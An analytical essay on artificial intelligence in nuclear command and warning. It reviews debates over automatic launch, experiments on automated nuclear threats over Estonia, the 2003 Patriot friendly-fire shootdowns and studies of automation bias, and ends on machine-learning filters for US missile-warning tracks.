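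Its most distinctive objection is that two such systems may behave unpredictably when they interact. The article compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when competing trading programs sent American share prices plunging in under an hour. The crash shows that automated systems can drive each other to extremes nobody intended. How well the comparison holds depends on whether each side's system can act without a person. Trading programs buy and sell by themselves, whereas two warning systems that only inform officers could trigger further warnings in each other, but people would still have to act on them. The article's reply is that people may willingly hand over control while believing they still have it. The film dramatises that possibility but is not evidence of how often it would happen.

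By January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had focused its concern on AI that advises human decision-makers. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) announced that the Doomsday Clock, the magazine's annual symbolic measure of how close humanity is to catastrophe, had moved four seconds closer to midnight. The statement refers to the head of US Strategic Command, who had said that a human would always make the final decision on nuclear use but that AI might conceivably enter the software that supports it. The Bulletin warned that relying too heavily on systems nobody can inspect could be a serious danger even if a human made the final decision. It considered the use of AI in planning and logistics fairly harmless.

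### Why leaders might keep the decision

In June 2026 AI Frontiers published a commentary arguing that researchers and funders had become fixated on an unlikely event, a government letting AI decide on a nuclear launch. It argues that no government will do this because opponents could manipulate the system's inputs, there is no record of nuclear wars to train it on, and the move would conflict with American law and a 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi. The main reason it gives is political. Leaders are very confident in their own judgment and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. An elected leader who proposed it would face an outcry, and an authoritarian one would be even less willing to share control.

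The commentary also argues that militaries have little use for AI in nuclear decisions, because they want it for repeatedly finding and striking moving targets, while nuclear war plans mostly involve large targets chosen long in advance. One study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence about ordinary procurement, but a government would be unlikely to publicly request proposals for a secret system like Perimeter.

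AI Frontiers argues that the danger comes from how people use AI outside nuclear launch systems. Governments race for an advantage they think will be permanent, and feel less secure as they do. Fakes and faulty analysis mislead them about each other, and new weapons leave them less time to think. AI Frontiers would therefore prioritize arms control for hypersonic weapons over rules on AI in nuclear launch.

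Several parts of this are persuasive, but its last mechanism is hard to reconcile with its claim that nuclear forces feel no pressure to automate. If hypersonic weapons cut decision time to a few minutes, they create the pressure that Lowther and McGiffin described. The argument about self-confident leaders is also weaker against their proposal than against a machine that selects the response itself. A president who chose every response himself might see automatic mode as a way to ensure that his decision was carried out. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* similarly argues that leaders would refuse to hand over this power, but concedes that Perimeter is a counterexample. Perimeter is only a partial counterexample, since the Soviet leadership probably kept an officer in the bunker.

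The commentary is also not quite fair to the Bulletin. It presents the fear of AI in nuclear decisions as a reason for the Doomsday Clock's move. The Bulletin did list this among its worries, but in its account of nuclear risk it focused on wars, failing arms control and growing arsenals, and mentioned military AI only in passing. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) also named expiring treaties and climate change among the main reasons.

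Both sides reject automatic launch, but they differ over AI's role in advising leaders. AI Frontiers argues that a leader is very unlikely to follow a machine against his own judgment. But that judgment may itself rest on the machine's work. The Arms Control Association's *'Skynet' Revisited* describes a future in which people keep the final authority while AI assesses the enemy's intentions and narrows down the possible responses. A president might then choose freely among three options without knowing which others the software had dropped. Some opponents of automatic launch also support using AI in an advisory role. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, expects the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions to outweigh the benefits, yet wants the Pentagon to use language models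 to study how conflicts escalate.

### What each side would have to show

Advocates of automatic launch would need to describe an attack that could stop every authorised order from reaching the submarines, and explain why better communication links or letters to the captains would not solve the problem. They would also need to show that the system would prevent more wars than it caused. Suppose that a month-long crisis carries a 1 per cent chance of deliberate attack, and that automatic mode halves it. Automatic mode would then reduce the overall risk of war only if the chance of a false launch that month stayed below half a per cent. If serious alarms came as often as the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and early 1980, the system would have to reject about 98 in every 100. Officers rejected all four, so this standard is not impossible, but a crisis might produce more alarms, and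 the halved risk of attack is purely an assumption.

Horowitz's side has to show that the second strike, including its communications as well as its submarines, will remain secure and that adversaries believe it will. The AI Frontiers argument depends on whether leaders would still insist on deciding for themselves once they expected to die in the first minutes of a war, but its evidence comes mostly from leaders who had no such fear. Those who want AI kept out of warning and advice altogether would need to show that it makes more mistakes than the officers and older computers that do the work now, or that people catch fewer of its mistakes. The 2023 Bulletin article lists ways AI could fail but does not make that comparison.

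## Experiments on automated nuclear threats

Lowther and McGiffin wanted an automatic response to deter an attack on the United States. An aggressor could use a similar system to protect a conquest, by announcing that the system will launch nuclear weapons if anyone interferes. Horowitz expects states that trust their second-strike capability to see little reason for risky automation, but even such a state might automate to protect a conquest. He and Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether the threat would work on British citizens and members of Parliament.

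### Gaining power by giving up control

A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a leader can make such a threat believable by giving up some control over what happens.

The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose a driver gains 1 point if only the other swerves, loses 1 if only he swerves, and loses 100 in a crash. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. In *Strategic moves and commitment*, Collins describes two stable outcomes, in each of which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. The payoffs don't determine which driver swerves, but one driver can settle it by throwing his steering wheel out of the window. He can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid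 a crash. This works only if the other driver sees it and knows that it can't be undone.

A driver can also win without giving up control completely. With these numbers, the other should swerve if he sees more than a 1 per cent chance that his opponent won't. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". One of his examples was two climbers roped together. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, but if one moves closer to the edge, both are more likely to fall, and the other may give in to end the danger. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* objects that this really does leave the outcome to chance, and the climber may slip.

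Governments have other ways to commit themselves to a threat. They can let officers in the field launch weapons, keep missiles on high alert, or make threats in public so that a leader who backs down is embarrassed at home. In each case, somebody still has to decide to fire. A computer that launches on a set signal, and ignores the consequences unless programmed to consider them, comes closer to removing that choice. The threat works only if the enemy knows about it, but the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Field quotes Dr Strangelove's complaint that secrecy defeats the point of a doomsday machine.

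Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear threats can achieve anything beyond a country's own defence. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose work Schwartz and Horowitz discuss, found little evidence in past crises that they can, because few people believe offensive nuclear threats. An invasion backed by such a threat is therefore a hard test of Schelling's idea.

### A Russian ultimatum over Estonia

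The experiments use a hypothetical scenario set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025 with Russia holding much of the country's east, Vladimir Putin is still president, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. Respondents read up to three versions of what Putin does next.

In the ambiguous version, Putin warns NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them, and does not mention nuclear weapons. In both explicit versions, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. Under the human-controlled threat, he would make the final decision to launch. Under the automated threat, artificial intelligence would launch the weapon as soon as Russian early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft.

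Each respondent then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line, and said whether Britain should join other NATO forces in crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz call the first measure credibility and the second effectiveness.

The two explicit threats differ in their triggers as well as in who decides. The human-controlled threat refers to an attack on Russian forces in Estonia, whereas the automated system would react to a missile launch or a deployment of aircraft, apparently anywhere. Respondents might have thought the automated threat more dangerous partly because more events could trigger it.

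### How the public answered

In study 1, in September 2023, 800 British citizens read the ambiguous warning and then one of the explicit nuclear threats, chosen at random. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 per cent after the ambiguous warning to 56 per cent after the explicit threat. Support for British missile and air strikes fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

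Automation strengthened the threat further. Respondents put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when a computer would decide than when Putin would, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. Twenty per cent strongly opposed crossing the line when a computer would decide, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin would. Overall support for crossing it varied less, between 42 and 47 per cent, so automation probably hardened some existing opposition as well as changing minds. In *Delegating Destruction*, the peer-reviewed version of the research, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) attribute the remaining support to Britain's treaty obligation and some respondents' belief that Russia was bluffing.

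The wording of study 1 made an effect easier to find because it told people that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision, while a real system might well include an override. For study 2, in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and the matching one about Putin, and surveyed about 1,060 people. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an essay about the experiments, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report a gap of over 13 points among more than 1,000 citizens. If that figure comes from study 2, as the sample size suggests, the milder wording did not weaken this effect. But study 2 no longer clearly showed that automation made people more willing to give way. The difference was in the expected direction but could have been due to chance.

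### How members of Parliament answered

In October 2024 the polling company YouGov surveyed 117 members of Parliament using the milder wording. Because the sample was small, each member read all three versions, with the two explicit threats in random order.

Automating the threat did little to make it more believable to the legislators. On average they put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the ambiguous warning, 38.5 per cent after the human-controlled threat and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz think legislators may understand nuclear deterrence better than the public, or have more faith in it.

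Yet the members were less willing to defy the automated threat. Support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower than under the human-controlled threat, a difference of ten or eleven people. The average on the full seven-point scale moved by only 0.18. The paper reports a p-value of about 0.04 for this shift, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in 25. The test appears to count only shifts in the predicted direction. This is defensible because Schwartz and Horowitz registered their prediction in advance, but a test that counted shifts in both directions would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 9-point difference is statistically stronger, though it depends on reducing seven possible answers to two.

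None of the three main effects of automation was clear in every study:

| Automated threat compared with human-controlled threat | Study 1: 800 citizens | Study 2: about 1,060 citizens | Study 3: 117 members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems more likely if NATO crosses the line | Yes | Yes | No clear difference |
| Less willingness to cross the line | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, slightly |
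| Accidental nuclear use seems more likely | Yes | Yes | No clear difference |

Oddly, legislators would give way more often to an automated threat even though they found it no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations but tested neither. Legislators may have felt less sure of their estimates, since the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer, and so preferred a limited loss to a possible catastrophe. Or they may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine. Study 1 also suggests that belief in the threat was only part of the mechanism, since it accounted for just over a quarter of automation's effect on people's willingness to give way.

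### When the danger of an accident helps

In study 1, automation added over 13 percentage points to the perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO respected the red line. A leader who wants to frighten an opponent may find this risk useful, although it would normally be an argument against building the system. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents could encourage the target to back down. Such a leader would have less reason to make the system safe, and even less reason to persuade others that it was safe.

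Fear of an accidental launch helps the threatener only if the target expects that yielding will end the crisis and get the machine switched off, or that fighting will make a mistake more likely. If the chance of a mistaken launch were 5 per cent whatever NATO did, that risk would give NATO no reason to yield. It is reasonable to expect fighting to raise the risk, because a system watching for NATO missiles has more to misread during a war.

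The country making the threat is also in danger, since NATO might retaliate for a mistaken launch. Suppose its leader values victory at 1 and counts nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. If automation makes the target 9 percentage points more likely to yield, the accident risk is worth taking only if automation adds less than about a 1 in 11,000 chance of accidental war. The 9-point figure comes from the legislators' answers, and a change in their opinions is not the same as a change in what a government would do.

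A failed automated threat could do far more harm than a failed ordinary one. If NATO attacks anyway, a leader who kept control of the launch decision can still back down, but a machine that nobody can stop will launch. Over 40 per cent of the public sample in study 1 supported crossing the line even after the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that governments facing nuclear threats declare publicly that they will not yield. Such a commitment by NATO might blunt the threat, but if neither side can back down, the result is a nuclear strike.

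Compared with the ambiguous warning, explicit threats also made British respondents see Russia as more dangerous, favour more military spending and become less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation did not add significantly to any of these effects in study 1, perhaps because opinions were already close to the ends of the scales. A leader willing to threaten openly may therefore expect little extra backlash from automating the threat. Any weapons the target added in response would also take years to arrive, too late to affect the crisis.

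### Proving that the machine is on

Given these risks, a leader might prefer to claim that the system is automatic while keeping the decision himself. The target knows this and will want proof. A driver in a game of chicken can show that he has given up control by throwing his steering wheel onto the road, but it is harder to show that software is in control. A state is very unlikely to share its source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Even if it did, outsiders couldn't be sure that the system was running that code or that it had no hidden override.

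Schwartz and Horowitz list some weaker forms of evidence. A state could demonstrate the system, or its leader could announce it publicly and risk embarrassment if the claim proved false. The target might also have evidence from intercepted messages or spies. A state caught bluffing would find it harder to convince anyone later.

The experiments avoided the problem of proof by having British and American intelligence agencies confirm, in both explicit versions, that Putin had given the order and, in the automated version, that the system was also on. The 2026 essay argues that a target need not be certain the system is real and that a reasonable chance might be enough. This is plausible, but the experiments did not vary how certain the intelligence was. If the effect shrank in proportion to belief, the 12-point increase in study 1 would fall to 3 points for a target that thought the claim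 had a one-in-four chance of being true.

The legislators seem to have doubted that the machine would work as described. If it did, nuclear use would be almost certain once NATO attacked, yet they put the chance at 39 per cent. They may have expected the system to fail, the intelligence to be wrong, or Putin to intervene. An override would make the system safer but weaken the threat, because NATO could attack and expect Putin to switch the machine off before it launched.

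### From survey answers to a real crisis

People answering a survey risk nothing and face no time pressure. In a real crisis, a British government would have secret intelligence and would consult its allies, some of whom might want different things. Schwartz and Horowitz defend the use of public samples by citing a review of 162 pairs of experiments, in which elites and the public nearly always responded in the same direction. Public opinion can also limit what leaders dare to do. But in their own experiments, results for the public and members of Parliament differed on whether automation made the threat more believable, and even members of Parliament mostly don't make decisions about war. In their essay, Schwartz and Horowitz call the 9- to 13-point shifts "meaningful but modest" and note that many respondents did not change their views.

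The surveys also don't show whether any leader would actually make the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz think most would not, because leaders dislike giving up personal control over crucial decisions. Soviet leaders did not take up the 1980s proposal to use Perimeter as such a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz expect leaders to be more tempted if they are losing a conventional war or fear being killed in a first strike. They add that an autocrat known to distrust his own military might more easily convince others that he had automated the launch.

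War games suggest that some people would give up control more readily. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs simulated nuclear crises, says in Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* that players who feared a total breakdown of command often wanted to automate their launch capability completely. They wanted to guarantee retaliation rather than win territory by threats. The game is short and stressful, and players usually did not specify how an automated system would work or whether anyone could build it before the crisis ended.

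## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and experiments on trust in machines

Most plans for automation in nuclear operations keep a person between the computer's report and the weapon. American soldiers had this role in Patriot air-defence batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and they shot down a British and an American aircraft within eleven days. Patriot carries no nuclear weapons, but its crews, like nuclear warning officers, had to judge quickly whether a computer's report of a missile was correct. Experiments on how people use a machine's advice help explain the crews' errors, though they apply less directly to nuclear warning.

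### The British Tornado

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies each one partly by how it flies. The computer also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground unit sends a coded challenge and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. In 2003 the batteries' task was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

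Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq had begun its descent towards a base in Kuwait when a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew challenged the object by IFF (identification friend or foe), received no reply and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence published the British inquiry's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

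The computer mistook the Tornado for a missile because its criteria were broad enough for a descending Tornado to meet them. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have. A reply to the encrypted IFF challenge would have prevented the error, but the aircraft's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. The inquiry thought the most likely cause was a type of power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. Allied aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, which the battery had not loaded. The inquiry concluded that the lack of this code made the accident more likely, although a power failure might have prevented both kinds of reply.

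The crew had few other ways to discover the mistake. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they did not have the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry put their decision time at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may count from different moments in the engagement. The inquiry also said that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

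### The American F/A-18

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook one for an Iraqi missile and notified the air defence command centre, which labelled the jet's path a missile track. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for its own position. US Central Command found that the matching reports had made all the operators "increasingly confident" that they were seeing one hostile missile. The centre ordered two interceptors fired, and they killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

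The batteries and the command centre were tracking the same aircraft with the same type of system, which left them open to a common-cause failure. Central Command's summary did not explain how they had confused a jet with a much faster missile, so the exact cause remains unclear. Their reports over Karbala agreed, which made the error more convincing. In June 1980, by contrast, screens at different American command posts had shown different attacks, which helped officers recognise NORAD's fault.

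### What the operators could check

People decided to fire at both aircraft. But a Patriot screen displays the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, so an operator sees a missile symbol where the radar has detected only a moving object. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made their own check by sending the object an IFF challenge, but the computer already counted a missing IFF reply as evidence of a missile, so the check added little new information.

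Central Command concluded that this crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It disciplined nobody over the F/A-18 either. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed the rules themselves, the crew's training and the computer's criteria among the causes.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and said the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This design suits a heavy missile attack, when people cannot examine every target. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and almost certainly stopped them all. But allied aircraft also made about 41,000 flights during the war, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

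Patriot shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000, yet friendly aircraft were the targets in two of the eleven engagements by American batteries. An operator who considered only the first figure would believe almost every missile report. Operators needed to know how often missile reports were false, but they had little chance to learn this.

Hawley reports that the Army's own operational tests had repeatedly shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but training and procedures did not include this information. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had also made crews more confident in the system. The Army gave key posts to inexperienced people, and its own board of inquiry criticised the training as "rote drills". The board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" a system to give to crews with such limited training. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*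 (Government Executive, 2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, officers had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft after twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles.

Over the years, engineers had also automated more of Patriot in response to new threats. The operators' job changed from running the system to supervising it, but the Army did not retrain them for the new role. Hawley warns against blaming them too much, since they did what the Army had taught them.

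### Too much trust and too little

In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, Horowitz illustrates automation bias with people who treat an algorithm that is right 80 per cent of the time as if it were right 95 per cent. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss something because the machine did not alert them.

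The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the rejection of machine advice that people should accept. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. Telling all crews to be more sceptical of computers could have helped the Patriot crews but would have made the error on the *Vincennes* more likely.

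Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s while studying pilots in highly automated cockpits. In a 1999 experiment that Horowitz quotes, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people who did a monitoring task alone did better than people who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. People with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and they followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were always correct.

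Horowitz and Hawley both count the Patriot shootdowns as automation bias. The label fits the training and the habit of trusting the system. It less clearly fits the decision of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because, as far as the British summary shows, they had no correct indicator to ignore. Their screen indicated a missile, their challenge got no reply, and a real anti-radiation missile might have killed them within a minute. A more sceptical crew might have waited, but without better information they would have had little reason to doubt the system.

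### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, tested for both errors in a study published in 2024. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Each person had to use the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the picture hidden and only seven or ten seconds for each.

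In most rounds, respondents gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. The remaining rounds had no advice and served as a control. Horowitz and Kahn could observe automation bias directly when someone switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after wrong advice from the AI.

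The main result, as Horowitz describes it in the Texas National Security Review interview, was that people who knew nothing about AI tended to reject its advice, people who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and people who knew more judged it better. The finding about the most knowledgeable group may rest on few people. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered the survey's questions about AI correctly, though the study's measure of AI background also included familiarity and experience.

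In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Of 529 cadets on a compulsory course, 236 took part. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. This group came from all nine countries, so the study does not compare cadets only with other Americans.

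| | Young public, nine countries | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 702 | 236 |
| Average share correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The estimates for wrong advice cover the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the answer, and adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Kahn and colleagues also give unadjusted rates of 9.0 per cent for the public and 3.9 per cent for the cadets. These rates are lower, apparently because they are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

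The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. The public sample had 1,592 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been correct in about half of them. If people rejected correct advice in 718 rounds, they rejected about nine in ten correct suggestions. It seems more likely that Kahn and colleagues counted everyone who kept their first answer, including people whose correct first answer matched the AI's. In that case, the study cannot show how common algorithm aversion was or that training left it unchanged.

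Cadets and the young public both followed human analysts almost as often as they followed AI, so much of the switching may reflect a willingness to take advice from anyone rather than a bias towards machines. Taking advice may even have been sensible for people who got only half of the practice rounds right, since they would have done as well by guessing.

### Whether training made the difference

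Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its students about military technology and the responsible use of AI. The cadets also had good reason to take the task seriously because they may one day have to use such systems in combat.

But people were not randomly assigned to West Point, so other differences between the cadets and the public could explain the cadets' advantage. The academy selects its students, and the cadets were already much better at identifying aircraft, so they had less need of advice. They were also mostly male, more of them studied science or engineering, and they took the test three years after the public did, when many more people had used AI. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences. In the same analysis, neither AI background nor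 practice score clearly predicted who would follow wrong advice. If AI education explained the cadets' advantage, people with more of it should also have done better within each group, although the AI measure may have been too crude to detect this.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the description said that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while the young public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But Horowitz and Kahn had set the advisers' accuracy at random, so those described as well tested were no more accurate than the others. Trusting such advisers more would protect the cadets only if the descriptions were true. The Soviet satellite system gave its false alarm of 1983 the highest reliability rating, and officers who relied on such assurances might have believed it more readily.

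The Patriot crews are the strongest evidence against a general claim that military training reduces automation bias. The British inquiry called the crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The effect of training depends on whether it shows people how a particular machine fails and gives them practice in noticing those failures. Military culture may also undo good training later, and none of the cadets in the study had yet served as an officer in a unit that expected fast firing. Kahn and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that if standing procedures required staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justified, errors would follow even if no individual was biased.

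### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz has used these findings in a model of how trust in a technology changes over time. At first, people are more enthusiastic about the technology than its performance justifies, and those who use it trust it too much. Accidents and disappointments then produce a trust gap, in which the technology keeps improving but people trust it less than they should. With more knowledge and experience, they reach calibration, where their expectations match what the technology can do.

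Horowitz gives the American Civil War as an example of a trust gap, because Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading and repeating rifles were ready. In nuclear warning, overconfidence could lead officers to accept a false alarm, while a trust gap might lead them to ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm or given leaders more time. Horowitz thinks a small trust gap might be useful in missile warning as a hedge against automation bias.

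The model explains how AI could be dangerous at one time and helpful at another, but it is conceptual, and he has not measured how long each period lasts. Patriot does not follow the sequence well. It had been in service for about twenty years when it shot down the Tornado, and experience had made its users more confident without making them better at judging when to trust it. People learn from experience only if they find out when the machine was wrong, and the crews did not hear about the misclassifications in tests. Engineers also kept changing the system, so the trust people had formed in one version might not suit the next.

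### From quick tests to a nuclear alarm

Respondents in the aircraft experiments made ten decisions in a few minutes, alone and with nothing at stake. A wrong answer had the same consequences in either direction. During a nuclear alarm, officers would work as a group under a chain of command, and a false alarm and a missed attack would have very different consequences, as Petrov recognised in 1983.

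Feedback differs even more. A person can learn how far to trust an aircraft classifier by checking its answers. American warning officers get plenty of feedback on false detections, but none has seen a real nuclear attack, so they can learn from experience only that alarms are false. This may help explain why they doubted the displays so quickly in June 1980. It could also make them slow to believe a real warning, which could lead to an error of omission, a type of error the West Point study could not measure.

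A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If machine learning removed most of the small false reports, officers would lose regular practice in doubting the system. They might then be less prepared for a rare, serious error, even though the system made fewer mistakes overall.

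Horowitz argues in the Texas National Security Review interview that the lack of real attacks to learn from is not a weakness unique to AI, because people who watch for missile launches learn from simulations too. He wants planners to ask who did the job before and how well they did it. This is a fair test, and a fallible algorithm would pass it in some tasks. But human oversight is a weaker safeguard if the officer and the algorithm learn from the same simulations, because both may accept a false alarm that the designers never imagined.

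### Giving people a chance to disagree

One remedy is to inject errors into training, so that people practise on a machine that is sometimes wrong. The Defense Science Board, in recommendations that Hawley quotes, wanted Patriot crews to face complex scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". This would address the main gap in their training, but it is harder to do safely in nuclear warning. An exercise that officers know about tests their skill but not how they would respond to a real alarm. If they are not told, they may start real precautions or come to assume that every strange report is a test. If supervisors injected one convincing false attack a month and the live system produced one every five years, 60 out of 61 would be tests. NORAD's experience in November 1979 is also a reason to keep such data off the live system.

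Independent displays would let people check the computer's conclusion. In 1979 and 1980, officers outside NORAD rejected its picture because they received some sensor data directly. A Patriot operator might have benefited from seeing the object's speed, height and path alongside the missile symbol, with a note of which criteria it had met, though such a display takes skill and time to read. A second screen that shows the same computer's conclusion in another form would not help. An explanation from the software is not a substitute for separate evidence either, since Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

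After the shootdowns, the Army tried to give crews a wider picture by moving the firing decision from two people in a van to a larger coordination centre in the battalion's command post. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent" in an operational test of the new software and this arrangement. The test crews' training had not gone to plan, so the test is weak evidence of how well the centre could work with competent staff, but it does show that a new command post could not make up for poor training. The senior Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended addressing the error closer to its source, with an IFF check after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

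A third remedy is to have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Respondents in the aircraft experiments always answered before receiving advice, so the cadets achieved their low error rate under a procedure that probably encouraged independent thought. People who see the machine's answer first, as Patriot crews do, might follow it more often. The experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much the order matters.

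Nuclear warning officers could not copy the procedure exactly, since they usually learn of a possible launch from the system itself. But an officer might first see the number of detections, their locations and the current political situation, and record how likely an attack seems before the computer's rating appears. Commanders would then know whether the officer had reached a judgment independently of the rating or had only repeated it. This step would take up some of the few minutes available. It could also lead officers to stick to a wrong first answer when the computer was right, and a useful trial would have to count those errors along with the false alarms that the procedure caught.

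## Artificial intelligence in missile warning and data fusion

American missile-warning operators track more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false events for every real one, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an announcement from the Space Force's procurement command. At that ratio, only five or six events a month involve a real missile. These events are tracks on an operator's screen, several steps short of a warning to the President. Rejecting thousands of them gives operators regular practice in doubting a machine, which Patriot crews lacked.

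The Space Force wants machine learning to remove most false tracks before anyone sees them. Other Pentagon offices want to use it to fuse intelligence reports with satellite and radar data.

### What the United States has and what it wants

Official announcements up to late 2026 describe a lot of new warning equipment but little working AI.

| Project | Status | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE, ground software for warning satellites | In use since September 2025 | More automation; AI not mentioned |
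| Long-range radar at Clear, Alaska | In use since December 2025 | "Proven" missile-defence algorithms |
| False-track filter | Funded and tested on recorded tracks; due to enter use in 2025 | Machine learning separates real events from false ones |
| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Proposals due in September 2026 | Would fuse sensor data and intelligence reports |
| Maintenance assistant for Minuteman III missiles | Sought by the Air Force in August 2026 | Would draw on scattered maintenance records |

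FORGE turns satellite signals into missile reports. Space Operations Command announced that a warning squadron in Colorado had accepted the new processing software on 23 September 2025, and called the software faster, more accurate and more automated. These improvements do not necessarily involve machine learning, because fixed rules can also produce them. The U.S. Space Force's *CFC LRDR operational acceptance* (2025) describes the Alaskan radar as using established algorithms.

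The clearest case of machine learning in the warning system is the false-track filter that Northrop Grumman developed for the Space-Based Infrared System, the main American warning satellites. According to Sodders, a study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks showed that the filter could remove 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real event. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reported that operational use would start in 2025. It is unclear whether it did, because Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, still says the filter would help "if successful".

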